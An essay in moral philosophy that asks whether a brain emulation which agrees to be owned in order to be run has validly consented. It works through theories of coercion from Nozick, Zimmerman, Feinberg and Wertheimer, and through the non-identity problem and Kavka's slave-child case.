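# Consent to being owned as the condition of being run: emulated minds, coercive offers and the non-identity problem

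## What an emulation would agree to, and at what moment

A brain emulation is a computer model of one scanned human brain, detailed enough to think and act as that person would. Nobody has built one, but philosophers and economists have long argued about how such minds would live and what others would owe them. Suppose that whoever holds the scan and the computers will run the emulation only if it agrees to be owned by them. The emulation may well agree, since otherwise it will not run. The question of whether this would count as consent draws on older disputes about coercion, exploitation and the creation of children, most of which philosophers conducted with ordinary human beings in mind.

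### Emulations, instances and ownership

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, call a model a simulation if it matches a brain's outputs by any means, and an emulation only if it produces those outputs by running the same internal causal dynamics, down to some chosen level of detail. They illustrate the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. Asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the language model will probably make one up, while an emulation would either retrieve the memory or report that it has none. The difference matters for consent because "I agree" from the diary model is a guess at what the diarist would have written, whereas an emulation's agreement results from the same process that would have produced the decision in the diarist's own head.

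*Mind Uploading* (Chalmers, 2014) describes the method many people expect to work first. A technician freezes the brain, analyses it layer by layer, records the neurons' positions and connections, and loads this data into a computer model of neural behaviour. The person whose brain is copied is the original. The procedure destroys the brain, and preserving it would require non-invasive imaging at a higher resolution than any current scanner can reach.

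The largest complete brain map so far is of a male fruit fly, with over 166,000 neurons. Modelling the 86 billion neurons of a human brain remains out of reach, according to Januszewski and Jain's *A connectomics milestone* (2026). The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* (May 2026) estimates that a full fruit-fly emulation is three to eight years away and a human one probably a few decades. The newest large project, reported in November in The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), will train a single model on brain imaging from about 100 people, so it will not emulate any one of them.

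Once a working emulation exists, making another only requires copying a file. *The Age of Em* (Hanson 2016), which works out what an economy of emulations might look like, describes the copy as a new mind with exactly the same memories and mental habits, whose experiences diverge from that point on. Each running copy is called an instance. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, point out that developing an emulation would take vastly more computing than running it, so its makers could profit by running many instances and selling their labour. A thousand instances started from the same scan and asked the same question in the same way would presumably answer alike. After that they would live separate lives, so a promise that one of them makes on its second day is not obviously a promise by the others.

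Owning an emulation means having a standing right to decide what work it does, who keeps the income, whether anyone copies it and whether it goes on running, while the emulation has no right to leave. This goes much further than owning the computer, because a firm could rent hardware to emulations that run their own affairs, as a landlord rents a flat to a tenant. It also goes further than employment, because an employee can resign. The League of Nations' Slavery Convention of 1926 defined slavery as a condition in which someone exercises any or all of the powers of ownership over a person. An emulation owned on these terms would fit that definition if the law counted it as a person.

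Some of the owner's powers have no counterpart in the history of slavery, though. No slaveholder could duplicate a worker, or suspend one for ten years and then resume them mid-sentence. An owner who may stop an emulation may also refuse to stop it. Emulations in Hanson's scenario usually have a right to suicide, but an owned emulation, as defined here, does not.

### The argument for validity

The case for holding the emulation to its word goes like this:

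1. Its life under ownership would be worth living, meaning good on balance for the emulation itself.
2. Nobody would have run it on any other terms.
3. It understands the terms.
4. It prefers living under them to the alternative.
5. Therefore its agreement binds. The owner may do whatever the terms allow, and the emulation has no ground for complaint.

Suppose a free life is worth 100 to the emulation, an owned life 20, and being stopped at once 0, where each figure measures how good the rest of its life would be from the moment it is asked. Premise 1 holds because 20 is above zero. Under premise 2, the free life is unavailable. Premise 4 holds because 20 is more than the 0 for being stopped. So all the premises can be true even if the emulation gets a fifth of what it would have had if free, and the argument would be the same if the owned life were worth 1.

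Premise 1 also requires that there be somebody for whom the life can be good, and Chalmers argues that there would be. He considers replacing a person's neurons one at a time with computational parts that do exactly the same job, so that the person's behaviour never changes. If consciousness disappeared along the way, it would either vanish when a single tiny component was replaced or fade while the person sincerely reported that nothing had changed. Chalmers finds both very hard to believe and concludes that consciousness most plausibly stays. Philosophers who think consciousness is essentially biological reject this conclusion. If they are right, there is no one to wrong, and the puzzle about ownership does not arise. The rest of the debate depends on the assumption that they are wrong.

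A separate worry about premise 1 is that the 20 is a forecast. The emulation can't withdraw once it accepts, and the owner controls most of what determines whether the forecast comes true.

The step from premise 4 to the conclusion needs an account of when agreement is binding. Valid consent is agreement that changes what others may do to the person who gives it, as when a patient's consent makes a surgeon's incision permissible rather than an assault. On the usual view, consent is valid only if the person is informed about what they are agreeing to, competent to decide, and acting voluntarily. The Nuremberg Code of 1947, which judges set out after trying Nazi doctors for their experiments on prisoners, contains all three conditions.

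Competence looks like the easiest condition of valid consent to meet. An emulation of a competent adult has that adult's memories and habits of mind, and should be able to read a contract as well as the original could. The first emulations may not be competent, however. In the scenario Bradley and Saad use, engineers arrive at a working emulation called Emma through long trial and error. Along the way, Emma passes through states resembling dreaming or psychosis, in which any agreement Emma gave would not count as consent.

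Being informed is harder than premise 3 suggests. An emulation can understand every clause and still be unable to check any of it, because someone else controls the inputs through which it learns about the world after the scan. Hanson imagines emulations that agree to spend some of their time in simulations they cannot tell from reality while inside. An emulation that hears "refuse and we will stop you" cannot independently find out whether this is true, or whether a rival firm would have run it free.

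The third and fourth premises have no bearing on whether the emulation's consent is voluntary. The victim of a robbery understands the terms and prefers handing over the wallet to the alternative, yet nobody thinks the robber thereby acquires a right to the money. If the emulation's case is different, the first two premises must explain why. The robber leaves the victim worse off than if they had never met, while the owner supposedly only benefits the emulation. Whether that difference is enough depends on whether the owner's proposal is a threat or an offer, a question on which philosophers have had worked-out theories since 1969, and on when the owner asks.

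### Three moments of asking

There are three points at which someone could put the question, and the alternative to agreement differs at each.

| Moment | Who answers | What follows a refusal | Worth of that to the emulation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement by the original | The human, before anyone runs a copy | No one makes a copy | Disputed: 0, or no value at all |
| Agreement at start-up | An instance that is already running | The owner stops it | 0 |
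| Agreement at restart | An emulation with some life behind it | It stays in storage | 0, plus whatever its chance of a later restart is worth |

Only someone who already exists can agree or refuse, so an emulation can never bargain over whether it will come into existence. This is a problem for the argument. Premise 2 is straightforwardly true before the first run, but at that point there is no emulation to understand or prefer anything. After start-up the instance can do both, but it already exists, and its agreement can secure only more running time. A defender can answer that the owner would never have started the instance without expecting it to agree, so its existence and the terms are inseparable. That may be right, but it is a claim about the owner's policy, and the instance did not agree to that policy.

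The original human could sign on behalf of copies that nobody has run yet. If the scan would leave them unharmed, they lose nothing by refusing. If the scan is destructive and they are dying anyway, refusing may mean giving up what looks like their only chance of survival, so they sign under considerable pressure.

Whether the signature can bind the emulation depends partly on whether the emulation is the same person as the signer. Chalmers imagines that Dave's brain is copied into a computer while his body carries on unharmed, leaving two conscious beings, BioDave and DigiDave. It is natural to think that Dave is BioDave and that DigiDave is a copy with a claim to some rights but not to Dave's possessions or friends. If so, Dave agreed to the ownership of somebody else, and people cannot ordinarily sign other people into servitude. On theories that tie identity to psychological continuity,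 DigiDave has a better claim to be Dave, and the agreement looks more like a promise that he made and now has to keep. On what Chalmers calls closest-continuer theories, the answer depends on whether the old body survived. Oddly, DigiDave would then be bound if the scan killed BioDave but not if BioDave survived.

The identity defence is weaker when there are many instances. Two instances running side by side are two people, so they cannot both be strictly identical with the one human who signed. There might also be no original to ask. Bradley and Saad's Emma starts out as a composite, with many settings averaged over the brains of thousands of people who eagerly volunteered to be scanned. None of those volunteers was in a position to agree to anything as Emma.

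The table's "disputed" entry reflects a disagreement about the value of never existing. Some philosophers would enter 0, since a person who never lives has nothing good and nothing bad, which makes the owned life a gain of 20. Others would leave the entry blank. They argue that if existing were better for the emulation than never existing, then never existing would have been worse for it, but there would have been no emulation for anything to be worse for. On this view, a life worth 20 can be good for the emulation without being better for it than never existing, so the owner cannot claim to have made it better off by creating it. The same difficulty underlies the non-identity problem, the puzzle of who is wronged by an act when the supposed victim would never have existed without it.

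If the owner seeks agreement at start-up, they start an instance, explain the terms, and stop it if it refuses. There is now someone who can consent, and the comparison is clear, 20 against 0. But the instance already has a lifetime of memories and plans of its own, and it will end within minutes if it refuses.

People can disagree about how bad that ending would be. Hanson expects emulations to see the end of a copy after a short task as choosing not to remember a part of themselves, rather than as a death. An instance that shared this attitude and knew that the scan was safe would feel little pressure to accept, while one that thought of itself as a separate person about to die would feel a great deal. So two instances could get the same offer in the same words, with the same consequences, and differ in how freely they answered because they held different views about personal identity.

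An owner can also restart the same scan and make the same person the same offer as often as it takes, with each instance having no memory of earlier attempts. No human negotiator can do this. If each new wording has a one-in-twenty chance of getting a yes, the owner will, on average, stop nineteen refusing instances before one accepts. That instance might be competent and understand every clause of the contract. But it would surely want to know that nineteen others with its own memories and values had refused, and an owner who withheld this would have trouble claiming that the consent was informed.

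**Agreement at restart.** In this case, an emulation has lived for a while before being stored, and someone will run it again only as property. It cannot answer questions while stored, so either it gave its answer beforehand or the owner has to wake it to ask. Waking it to ask is much like asking at start-up, except that the emulation has more to go back to.

Refusal is less final here, provided that nobody deletes the file. Suppose a free life is worth 100 to the emulation and an owned life is worth 20. If it thinks there is a probability *p* that somebody will one day run it free, refusing is worth 100 × *p*, so an emulation that minds neither delay nor risk does better to refuse whenever *p* is above one in five. Its choice therefore depends on what it believes about the future, and the party making the offer may be its only source of information about it.

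How the emulation came to be in storage also matters. If it could no longer pay for hardware, a stranger who offers to run it did not cause its predicament. If the would-be owner switched it off to make the proposal, that party took away a free life worth 100, and comparing the 20 with 0 leaves out the most important fact in the case. The situation a proposal should be compared with is called its baseline, and much of the theory of coercion is about how to choose one.

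### Valid consent and permissible ownership

In the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, MIT doctoral student Catherine Liang mentions consent, ownership and the legal rights of digital minds among the concerns uploading would raise. It helps to treat consent and ownership separately, because resolving one does not resolve the other.

Ownership could be wrong even if the emulation's consent were valid, because consent removes only the complaint of the person who gives it. Other people might object to living in a society that has a market in minds, and later instances might object to terms that an earlier one accepted. Many legal systems refuse to enforce a slavery contract however willingly someone signed it, and a person can support that refusal without believing that everyone who signs such a contract is confused or forced.

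If the consent is invalid, the emulation's agreement gives the owner no authority over it. Running it may still have been permissible, since doctors treat unconscious patients without consent and are usually right to do so. The verdict also may not leave the emulation better off, because an owner who learns that no such agreement will ever be valid could either run emulations without owning them, at 100 each, or never run the scan.

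## Whether the proposal is a threat or an offer: theories of coercion, 1969 to 1987

Whether the owner is in a better position than the robber depends on what coercion is, and philosophers had written little about that before 1969. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, earlier writers mostly linked coercion to force and to the state's power to punish. In his 1969 paper "Coercion", the American philosopher Robert Nozick looked instead at proposals, in which one party says what will happen if the other refuses, and the other gives in to avoid it.

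### Nozick's two baselines

In slightly simplified form, Nozick's conditions imply that an owner coerces an emulation into agreeing if and only if:

1. The owner wants to keep the emulation from refusing.
2. The owner tells the emulation that refusing will have some consequence, which the owner will bring about.
3. This consequence makes refusing less attractive to the emulation than agreeing.
4. The emulation believes the owner.
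5. The emulation agrees.
6. It agrees partly to avoid the consequence.

An owner at start-up could easily meet all six conditions, but so could a travel agent who won't provide a holiday unless the customer pays for it. The consequence of refusing therefore also has to amount to a threat. A threat would leave the recipient worse off than some baseline, while an offer would not.

If coercion requires the emulation to agree, then an owner who stops nineteen instances that refuse before a twentieth agrees has coerced only the twentieth. This is odd, because the other nineteen lost more. Some later writers therefore distinguish coercion, which has to succeed, from coerciveness, which a failed attempt can also have.

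Every conditional proposal has two halves. The owner's are "if you accept, I will keep you running" and "if you refuse, I will stop you". Whether the proposal is a threat or an offer depends on how the half the recipient likes less, here the stopping, compares with the baseline. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a robber and a drug company could both say "your money or your life". The company's customer would have died without the proposal, whereas the robber's victim would have kept both money and life.

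For Nozick the baseline is the normal or expected course of events. But "expected" can mean either predicted or morally required, and he showed the difference with the case of a slave. A slaveholder beats his slave every day for no particular reason. One morning he proposes to skip the beating if the slave does some unpleasant task. A beating was predictable, so refusing leaves the slave no worse off than predicted, and the proposal is an offer. But morality requires the slaveholder not to beat him at all. Compared with that, refusing leaves the slave worse off, and the proposal is a threat. When the two baselines differ, Nozick uses the one the recipient prefers. The slave prefers not to be beaten, so the proposal is a threat.

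Nozick's rule doesn't always select the moral baseline. Suppose a dealer usually sells an addict a dose for $20 and one day demands an unpleasant task as well. The dealer morally ought to sell nothing, but the addict prefers the usual sale, so Nozick counts the new demand as a threat. *Coercion* (2026), a university handout on Nozick's paper, objects that a shop that suddenly raises the price of bread may be making a bad offer but isn't threatening anybody. The same disagreement would arise over a company that has run an emulation in return for rent and now demands ownership of it. By Nozick's rule, the company is making a threat even if it never owed the emulation a server.

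At start-up, the rule strongly favours the emulation. The instance prefers whichever course of events keeps it running, so "sign or I will stop you" is a threat if running minds usually go on running or if the owner has a duty to keep them running. It is an offer only if stopping the instance would be both usual and permissible. The moral baseline is essential because owners can change what is usual. An owner who has stopped every refuser for ten years has made stopping the expected outcome, just as the slaveholder did with the beatings. If only the expected course of events counted, that record would turn the threat into an offer.

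Nozick also distinguished threats from warnings. The handout illustrates this with an employer who announces that the firm will close if the workers vote for a union. The announcement is a threat if the employer would rather stay open and commits to closing only to deter the vote, and a warning if the firm would close anyway and the employer merely wants the workers to know. People dispute what to call it when the employer would close anyway but makes the announcement to deter the vote. An owner who cannot afford to run a free emulation might therefore be giving a warning. But an owner who could profitably rent servers to it, and stops emulations that refuse to be owned only to make refusing unattractive, is making a threat if the other conditions hold.

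### Whether the owner blocks a better alternative

Zimmerman (1981), in *Coercive Wage Offers*, asked whether a wage offer can be coercive when the worker's alternative is starvation. He thought that some genuine offers coerce, and that we can identify them without first deciding who has a right to what. He kept the expected course of events as the baseline and conceded that the slaveholder makes an offer. In his view, the offer is coercive because the slave would strongly prefer to start from a situation in which he is not a slave, and the slaveholder prevents this.

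A person would always prefer some better starting point, so Zimmerman adds two restrictions. The better situation must be technologically and economically feasible, and the proposer must be preventing the recipient from having it. He illustrates the second restriction with an island whose two factories both offer terrible jobs. The owner of one factory kidnaps a man from the mainland, abandons him on the beach, and returns the next day to offer him work instead of starvation. In a second version, the other owner, who had nothing to do with the kidnapping, reaches the beach first and makes the same offer. Both owners exploit the man, but only the kidnapper coerces him, because only the kidnapper cut him off from jobs on the mainland.

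Zimmerman's discussion of penicillin is closer to the emulation's case. Zimmerman is inclined to say that a seller who quietly corners the market and then charges a sick customer an outrageous price coerces the customer. A seller who charges the same price after an accident destroys everyone else's penicillin merely exploits the customer. So it matters why an owner has the only scan. If a fire destroyed the other copies, the owner resembles the second seller. If the owner bought up and deleted the other copies, or sues anyone who offers to run the emulation for free, the owner coerces the emulation.

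Many cases would fall between these. For example, an owner might have paid for the scan, made only one file, and now refuse to give a copy to a charity that would run it free. This might count as preventing a better alternative or as merely declining to help. Zimmerman met the same difficulty in the case of a group in Youngstown, Ohio, that tried to buy a steel plant its parent company was abandoning and found the capital markets closed to it. He left open whether this kind of control over capital counts as prevention.

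The answer affects whether the owner can argue that a better alternative is unaffordable. Zimmerman holds that the proposer's costs count against the feasibility of that alternative only if the proposer merely fails to provide it, rather than preventing it. Freeing a slave may ruin the slaveholder, but freedom is still feasible because the slaveholder is the one preventing it. Similarly, an owner can cite the cost of computing if they merely decline to pay for a free emulation's servers, but not if they block the charity.

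If there is no charity, the only alternative at start-up is for the owner to keep running the instance without owning it. An owner who presses a stop button seems to prevent this, while one who sets a ten-minute timer in advance and then declines to extend it seems merely not to help. The instance would be in the same position either way, and it is hard to believe that the validity of its consent depends on which design the engineers chose.

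At restart, the history of the case matters more. A company that switched off a paying emulation in order to make its proposal is like the kidnapper. It is less clear whether the comparison holds if the company switched the emulation off for another reason and thought of the proposal only later. Zimmerman describes two prosecutors who differ in this way. One brings a heavy charge because he believes he can prove it, and afterwards thinks of offering a plea bargain. The other knows his case is weak and brings the charge to scare the defendant into a bargain. Zimmerman's intuition is that only the second prosecutor coerces, though he is unsure whether coercion always requires such an intention.

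An industry might also prevent free hosting even if no single company does. If every company runs emulations only as property, an emulation would face the same choice if any one company were absent. Zimmerman addressed this problem for wages by imagining the whole practice absent, rather than one employer, and by considering what employers do together, such as lobbying. Similarly, companies that jointly got free hosting banned would have prevented it, even though each could truthfully say that its terms were no worse than the others'.

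### The lecherous millionaire

Zimmerman holds that the factory owner who finds the kidnapped man on the beach exploits him without coercing him. Feinberg (1986), in *Harm to Self*, thought this was too kind to opportunists. His main example is a poor woman whose child will die without expensive surgery. A millionaire who had no part in causing the illness will pay for the surgery if she becomes his mistress for a period. His proposal is an offer, because it gives her an option she lacked before and leaves her no worse off. Yet to her it is as irresistible as a gunman's threat to shoot the child unless she sleeps with him.

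Feinberg concludes that an offer can increase someone's freedom on balance and still coerce them into a particular act. An employee in New York who gets a better offer from Houston is not coerced, however hard the offer is to turn down, because both options are good. An offer is coercive when the alternatives are an intolerable evil and a lesser evil that the proposer wants the person to choose.

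Feinberg measures the pressure by what the person would lose under each alternative. Suppose again that a free life is worth 100 to the emulation, an owned life 20, and stopping 0. An instance that remembers a free human life might count its losses from there, so that it would lose 80 by being owned and 100 by stopping. The two losses differ by 20 and add up to 180, and the least it can lose is 80.

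These measures can move in opposite directions. Alan Fuchs, whom Feinberg quotes, imagined the mother entering a club where each millionaire asks less of her than the last: to become his mistress, to undress, to give him a kiss, or just to pour him a brandy. The gap between accepting and refusing is widest for the brandy, yet she accepts that offer most willingly. If an owner improves the terms until an owned life is worth 60, the gap likewise grows from 20 to 60, while the sum falls to 140 and the least possible loss to 40. So the fact that an emulation would be crazy to refuse is poor evidence that the owner is coercing it.

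However, applying any of these measures raises the problem of where to start counting. If the instance counts from 0, ownership is a gain of 20, so the instance faces no evil and is under no pressure. Feinberg leaves the starting point to the recipient's own values, which is reasonable for a mother who knows what she dreads. But a newly started instance could count from the life it remembers or from not being run at all, and the result depends on which it chooses, much as Nozick's result depends on the baseline.

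Feinberg still needs a way to distinguish threats from offers, and he rejects the moral baseline. Instead he compares the proposal with what the recipient could normally expect, given general practice. This makes the slaveholder's proposal an offer, contrary to Nozick. It makes a boatman's demand for $10,000 to rescue a drowning swimmer a threat, because people in boats generally do rescue swimmers. If people in boats were generally pirates, the same demand would be an offer. Where killing prisoners is normal, a conqueror who spares a captured soldier in return for lifelong allegiance makes an offer, though a coercive one. In a society that routinely deleted running minds, "Sign or I will stop you" would resemble the conqueror's offer.

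For the emulation, the effect of coercion on consent matters more. Feinberg thinks that all coercion makes consent less voluntary but doesn't always invalidate it. Consent is normally void if the proposer deliberately created the predicament in order to exploit it, but often stands if the proposer merely found the victim in trouble. This distinction is easy to apply at restart but awkward at start-up, because the owner deliberately put the instance in its position but did not take it from a better one, unless the instance is the original human continuing.

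Feinberg holds that consent to an opportunist's coercive offer can be voluntary enough to excuse what he has already done but not voluntary enough to bind the person who consented for the future. Suppose the mother promises to become the millionaire's permanent mistress, he pays for the surgery, and she then changes her mind. In Feinberg's view, she has broken no valid contract, because the offer was coercive and its terms grossly harsh. If she had slept with him before changing her mind, however, her consent would still protect him from a charge of rape.

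This would be a bad result for an owner. The emulation's agreement might excuse the owner for putting it to work so far, but the emulation could withdraw that agreement tomorrow. Ownership includes the emulation's having no right to leave, so an agreement that excuses only past work doesn't establish ownership. Feinberg's general rule that irrevocable choices must be more voluntary supports the same conclusion. He devised the rule for people who risk harming themselves, and signing away every later chance to leave is about as irrevocable as a choice can be.

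### Wertheimer's two-part test

Alan Wertheimer's *Coercion* (1987) draws on how American courts treat contracts, confessions, plea bargains and medical consent. He holds that a proposal is coercive only if the proposer threatens to make the recipient worse off than the recipient ought to be, usually by violating a right, and the recipient has no reasonable choice but to give in. Someone threatened with a beating might have no reasonable choice but to sign a contract, but could still reasonably be expected to refuse to commit murder.

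In *Legal and Extra Legal Voluntariness*, a reply to a critic, Wertheimer insists that the two tests be independent. If a proposal were wrongful simply because it left the recipient no choice, the requirement of wrongfulness would add nothing. So the owner is not acting wrongly just because refusal is fatal, and there must be a separate reason why the owner may not stop the instance.

At start-up, an instance has no reasonable choice but to accept ownership, at least if it dreads its own end. Whether the proposal is coercive then depends on whether the instance has a right to go on running. At restart, a company that switched off a paying emulation without justification owes it a restart, so refusing to run it is wrongful. But if the emulation has a good enough chance of finding a free host later, staying in storage may be an acceptable alternative. An emulation that accepted ownership anyway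 might have made a mistake, but it could not easily claim that it had no choice.

The original human has the weakest claim of coercion. Companies do not normally give away emulations, and it is hard to see why a healthy person would have a right to one, so offering to make one on condition of ownership is like the travel agent's offer. A dying person is under much more pressure, which may make the offer coercive on Feinberg's view. On Wertheimer's view, it could be coercive only if the dying person had a right to be emulated.

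| | Agreement by the original | Agreement at start-up | Agreement at restart |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nozick | Offer, unless free emulation is usual or a duty | Threat if continued running is usual or a duty; otherwise an offer | Threat if a restart is usual or a duty; otherwise an offer |
| Zimmerman | Coercive if the owner blocks a feasible free provider | Coercive if the owner prevents free running; unclear if the owner only withholds servers | Coercive if the owner caused the storage in order to bargain, or blocks a free host |
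| Feinberg | Not coercive for the healthy; may be coercive for the dying, though often valid | Coercive if the instance regards both outcomes as evils; validity disputed | As at start-up, and normally void if the owner caused the storage in order to bargain |
| Wertheimer | Not coercive without a right to emulation | Coercive if the instance has a right to go on running and dreads its end | Coercive if the emulation has a right to a restart and storage is unacceptable |

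An emulation that wakes up already bound by the original's signature doesn't fit any column, and Nozick's conditions cannot apply, because nobody has proposed anything to it. If the owner keeps it from leaving, that is direct force, which Nozick left out of his account but older writers would have regarded as an obvious case of coercion.

### The charge of circularity

Under both Nozick's rule and Wertheimer's test, whether the proposal made at start-up is a threat or an offer can depend on what the owner owes a running mind. Someone who thinks the owner owes it nothing will see an offer, while someone who thinks every mind has a right to run free will see a threat. But what the emulation is owed was the original question, and the theory of coercion looks useless if people have to answer that question before they can say whether the consent is valid.

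Zimmerman made this complaint about wages. Socialists and defenders of the market have long argued over whether workers are free to refuse the wages they are offered. If coercion depended on prior rights, he says, the argument would be about justice, and once people had settled the question of justice, nobody would care whether the wage offer was coercive. He also thinks a moral baseline gives the wrong explanation of why coercion is bad. In his view, it is bad because it frustrates the victim's wish not to face the forced choice at all, or because the coercer uses the victim's preferences as a mere means. One can describe either reason without mentioning a prior duty.

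It is very hard to set the baseline without appealing to rights. Michael Gorr suggested letting the recipient's preferences settle it in every case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that most people would prefer free electricity, so a company that cuts off customers who don't pay would be coercing them. Zimmerman's test has a similar weakness. According to Scott Anderson's later survey, also called *Coercive Wage Offers*, Lawrence Alexander argued in 1983 that capitalists could always hand over all their capital to the workers. By refusing, they "prevent" something the workers would prefer, so the test makes essentially every wage offer coercive. An emulation might likewise prefer to be given the whole data centre, and the natural way to exclude that preference from the test is to appeal to the company's right to keep its property.

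An editor of the journal that published Zimmerman's paper put a sharper case to him. A man needs a car to earn his living. In one version, he buys a car, and years later a thief takes it and offers to return it if the man does an unpleasant task. In the other, the man stole the car from someone who has many, and the rightful owner takes it back and makes the same offer. Zimmerman is sure that the thief's offer is coercive but unsure about the rightful owner's. The only important difference is who has a right to the car. Suppose one emulation is evicted from servers it had paid for and another from servers it had hacked. Anyone who would judge the two evictions differently is also using a moral baseline.

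A better reply to the charge of circularity is that the right in the premise and the right in the conclusion can be different. We can call a contract signed at gunpoint void without knowing whether its terms are fair, because the other party had no right to shoot. Similarly, "sign or I will stop you" is a threat if the owner has no right to stop a running mind. This leaves open whether the mind could sell its freedom if no one were threatening it. Someone who believes both that a running mind has a right to go on running and that adults may sell themselves into slavery should still reject the agreement at start-up.

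The charge of circularity is more damaging to an owner who says "I may stop the emulation because it is mine". The agreement was supposed to make the emulation the owner's property. If it was already property, the agreement was unnecessary, and if it was not, the owner needs some other reason why stopping it is allowed, such as owning the computer. That might justify refusing to run an emulation that can't pay for its servers, but it is a much weaker reason for stopping one that can. How far a creator's duties go beyond a landlord's is a separate dispute.

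Even if the owner has a right to stop the instance, the proposal might still be wrong. Blackmailers often threaten to do things they have a right to do, such as telling the truth about somebody. Stephen White argued in 2017, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that such threats are wrong because they unfairly make the victim responsible for whether the threatener carries them out. An owner who says "whether you stop is up to you" does something similar. White's argument goes further than Wertheimer's test, and it needs an explanation of why ordinary bargaining doesn't do the same.

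### Why the surgeon's consent form is different

An emulation with only one acceptable option may still be able to consent. A patient with a burst appendix has only one acceptable option too, and can validly consent to surgery. Serena Olsaretti, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes, calls a choice non-voluntary if the person makes it because they have no acceptable alternative. By that definition the patient's choice is usually non-voluntary. But it is much easier to believe that valid consent doesn't require voluntariness in this sense than that nearly all emergency surgery is done without consent.

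Feinberg explains this with a smaller example. A severe headache might make someone's agreement to a complicated contract less than fully voluntary, but it would be silly to say that it invalidates their decision to take an aspirin, because the headache is part of the situation they are responding to. The same goes for the burst appendix. Another of his examples shows that whether consent counts as voluntary can depend on which circumstances are treated as fixed. A prisoner with forty-one years left to serve can cut that to one year by joining a dangerous medical experiment. His agreement may be voluntary if his imprisonment is taken as given, but not if normal life is the comparison. An owner will naturally want everyone to treat the emulation's dependence on the owner's computer as a fact of life, like the burst appendix, but the owner can change that dependence.

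The patient's consent passes Wertheimer's test because the surgeon does not threaten to wrong the patient. The disease kills a patient who refuses surgery, whereas the owner stops an instance that refuses at start-up. That difference disappears in some restart cases, where a stranger finds an emulation that nobody else will run. Like the surgeon, the stranger did not cause the predicament.

A surgeon needs consent to cut because removing an appendix requires cutting, but running an emulation does not require owning it. A closer comparison is a surgeon who will operate only if the patient becomes their servant for life. A patient who agrees has validly consented to the operation, but it would be strange to conclude that the promise of servitude is also valid just because the patient made it at the same time. Similarly, an emulation can validly agree to be run without validly agreeing to be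 owned.

This account is incomplete, because surgeons also charge fees, and a fee is no more a part of removing an appendix than servitude is. A reasonable fee leaves the patient free to go home and pay it off. The stranger who restarts an emulation could likewise charge rent for the servers, and the emulation's agreement to pay would be as valid as the patient's. If the rent were far too high, the emulation could call the deal unfair without having to show that the stranger had coerced it.

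## Creating someone in order to use them, 1974 to 1992

The surgeon and the stranger both deal with somebody who already exists. An owner who starts a new emulation can also claim that, without ownership, the emulation would not exist to complain. People have long defended eating meat in the same way, arguing that farm animals would never have lived if nobody ate them.

### The Logic of the Larder

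In *The Humanities of Diet* (1914), Henry Salt, an English campaigner for animals, goes through the usual defences of eating meat. He most enjoys the one he calls the logic of the larder, the claim that animals would rather live and be eaten than not live at all. He dismisses it as "an imaginary ante-natal choice in an imaginary ante-natal condition". In *A Metaphysic of the Larder*, a later reply to the clergyman Dean Inge, he rejects any reasoning that compares existing with not existing. He cites the Roman poet Lucretius, who asked what harm it would have done us never to have been born.

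An owner has to start an emulation before asking whether it accepts the terms of its creation, and by then it already exists. This is a problem for an owner who might argue that the emulation's choice need not be imaginary because, unlike a pig, it can be asked.

Robert Nozick had a different objection, which works even if the comparison makes sense. Five years after his paper on coercion, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (Nozick 1974), he applied the larger argument to people. He imagined that overpopulation has led every couple to limit themselves to a fixed number of children. A couple who have reached the limit propose to have one more and to sacrifice or eat it at the age of three, or twenty-three. They point out that the child will not exist unless others allow this, and that a few years of life are surely better than none.

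Without disputing either point, Nozick replies that a person who exists can make claims on others, "even against those whose purpose in creating him was to violate those claims". The fact that a life is good on balance does not make everything that happens in it permissible. If the parents' plan leaves the child with a life worth 20, the fact that 20 is more than 0 doesn't show that they may carry it out.

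Nozick also states the general rule that the couple would need. Under this rule, parents could do anything to a child if they would not have had the child without permission to do it, and if the child is still better off than if it had not been born. An owner who says "I would never have run you on any other terms, and your life is worth living" relies on the same rule. Nozick says that the moral objections to such a system would be worth pursuing, but he does not pursue them. He remarks that some people will think the only problem is administering the permission accurately.

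That trouble would be considerable, because every owner has a reason to claim that they would not have run the emulation free. But even if everybody were honest, the rule would have the strange result of letting creators do more to the person they create the less they care about them. Someone who cared only about profit could take nearly everything from the emulation, while someone who loved the original and would gladly have run the scan free could take nothing.

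Nozick's remark leaves open whether the emulation could give its claims away. Elsewhere in the book he says that a free system would let a person sell himself into slavery. So on his view, creating an emulation gives the owner no authority over it, though a voluntary agreement might. The owner would have to obtain that agreement without coercion, but "sign or I will stop you" could easily count as a threat under Nozick's 1969 rule.

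### Kavka's slave child

Gregory Kavka's *The Paradox of Future Individuals* (1982, sometimes dated 1981) describes a harder case, in which the people who create the child are not the ones who use him. A couple sign a contract to conceive a child and hand him over at birth to a wealthy man as a slave, in return for $50,000. They want the money for a yacht, as Kazez retells it in *The Ethics of Procreation* (2010), and they know they can't back out once they have signed. The master turns out to be fairly enlightened. The boy's life is much worse than a free person's, but it is worth living, as he would insist if asked, and he does not wish he had never been born.

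Rendall (2011), in *Non-identity, Sufficiency and Exploitation*, also notes that the couple have no way, legal or illegal, to free the boy. This means they don't wrong him by leaving him in slavery after his birth, because once he exists and can have claims, they can do nothing about his situation. Nozick's remark therefore applies most directly to the master, who keeps an existing person as a slave, and it is less clear what the couple did to the boy.

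The couple did not deprive the boy of a free life. If they had refused the contract and had a child anyway, they would almost certainly have conceived at a different moment, from a different sperm, and the free child would have been the boy's brother or sister. If they had stayed childless, there would have been no child. Kavka nevertheless calls what the couple do outrageous, and hardly anyone disagrees.

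### The non-identity problem, premise by premise

Kavka credited the general argument to Robert Adams, Derek Parfit and Thomas Schwartz, who had discovered it independently. Parfit, a British philosopher, gave the problem its name in his book *Reasons and Persons*. Applied to the slave child, the argument goes like this:

1. If the couple had not signed the contract, this particular boy would never have existed.
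2. His life is worth living.
3. A life worth living is not worse for the person who lives it than never existing.
4. So signing the contract was not worse for the boy.
5. It was not worse for anybody else.
6. An act is wrong only if it is worse for somebody.
7. So signing the contract was not wrong.

Premises 2 and 5 are stipulations. A real slave contract would probably hurt other people, but it would be odd if that were the only objection to this one.

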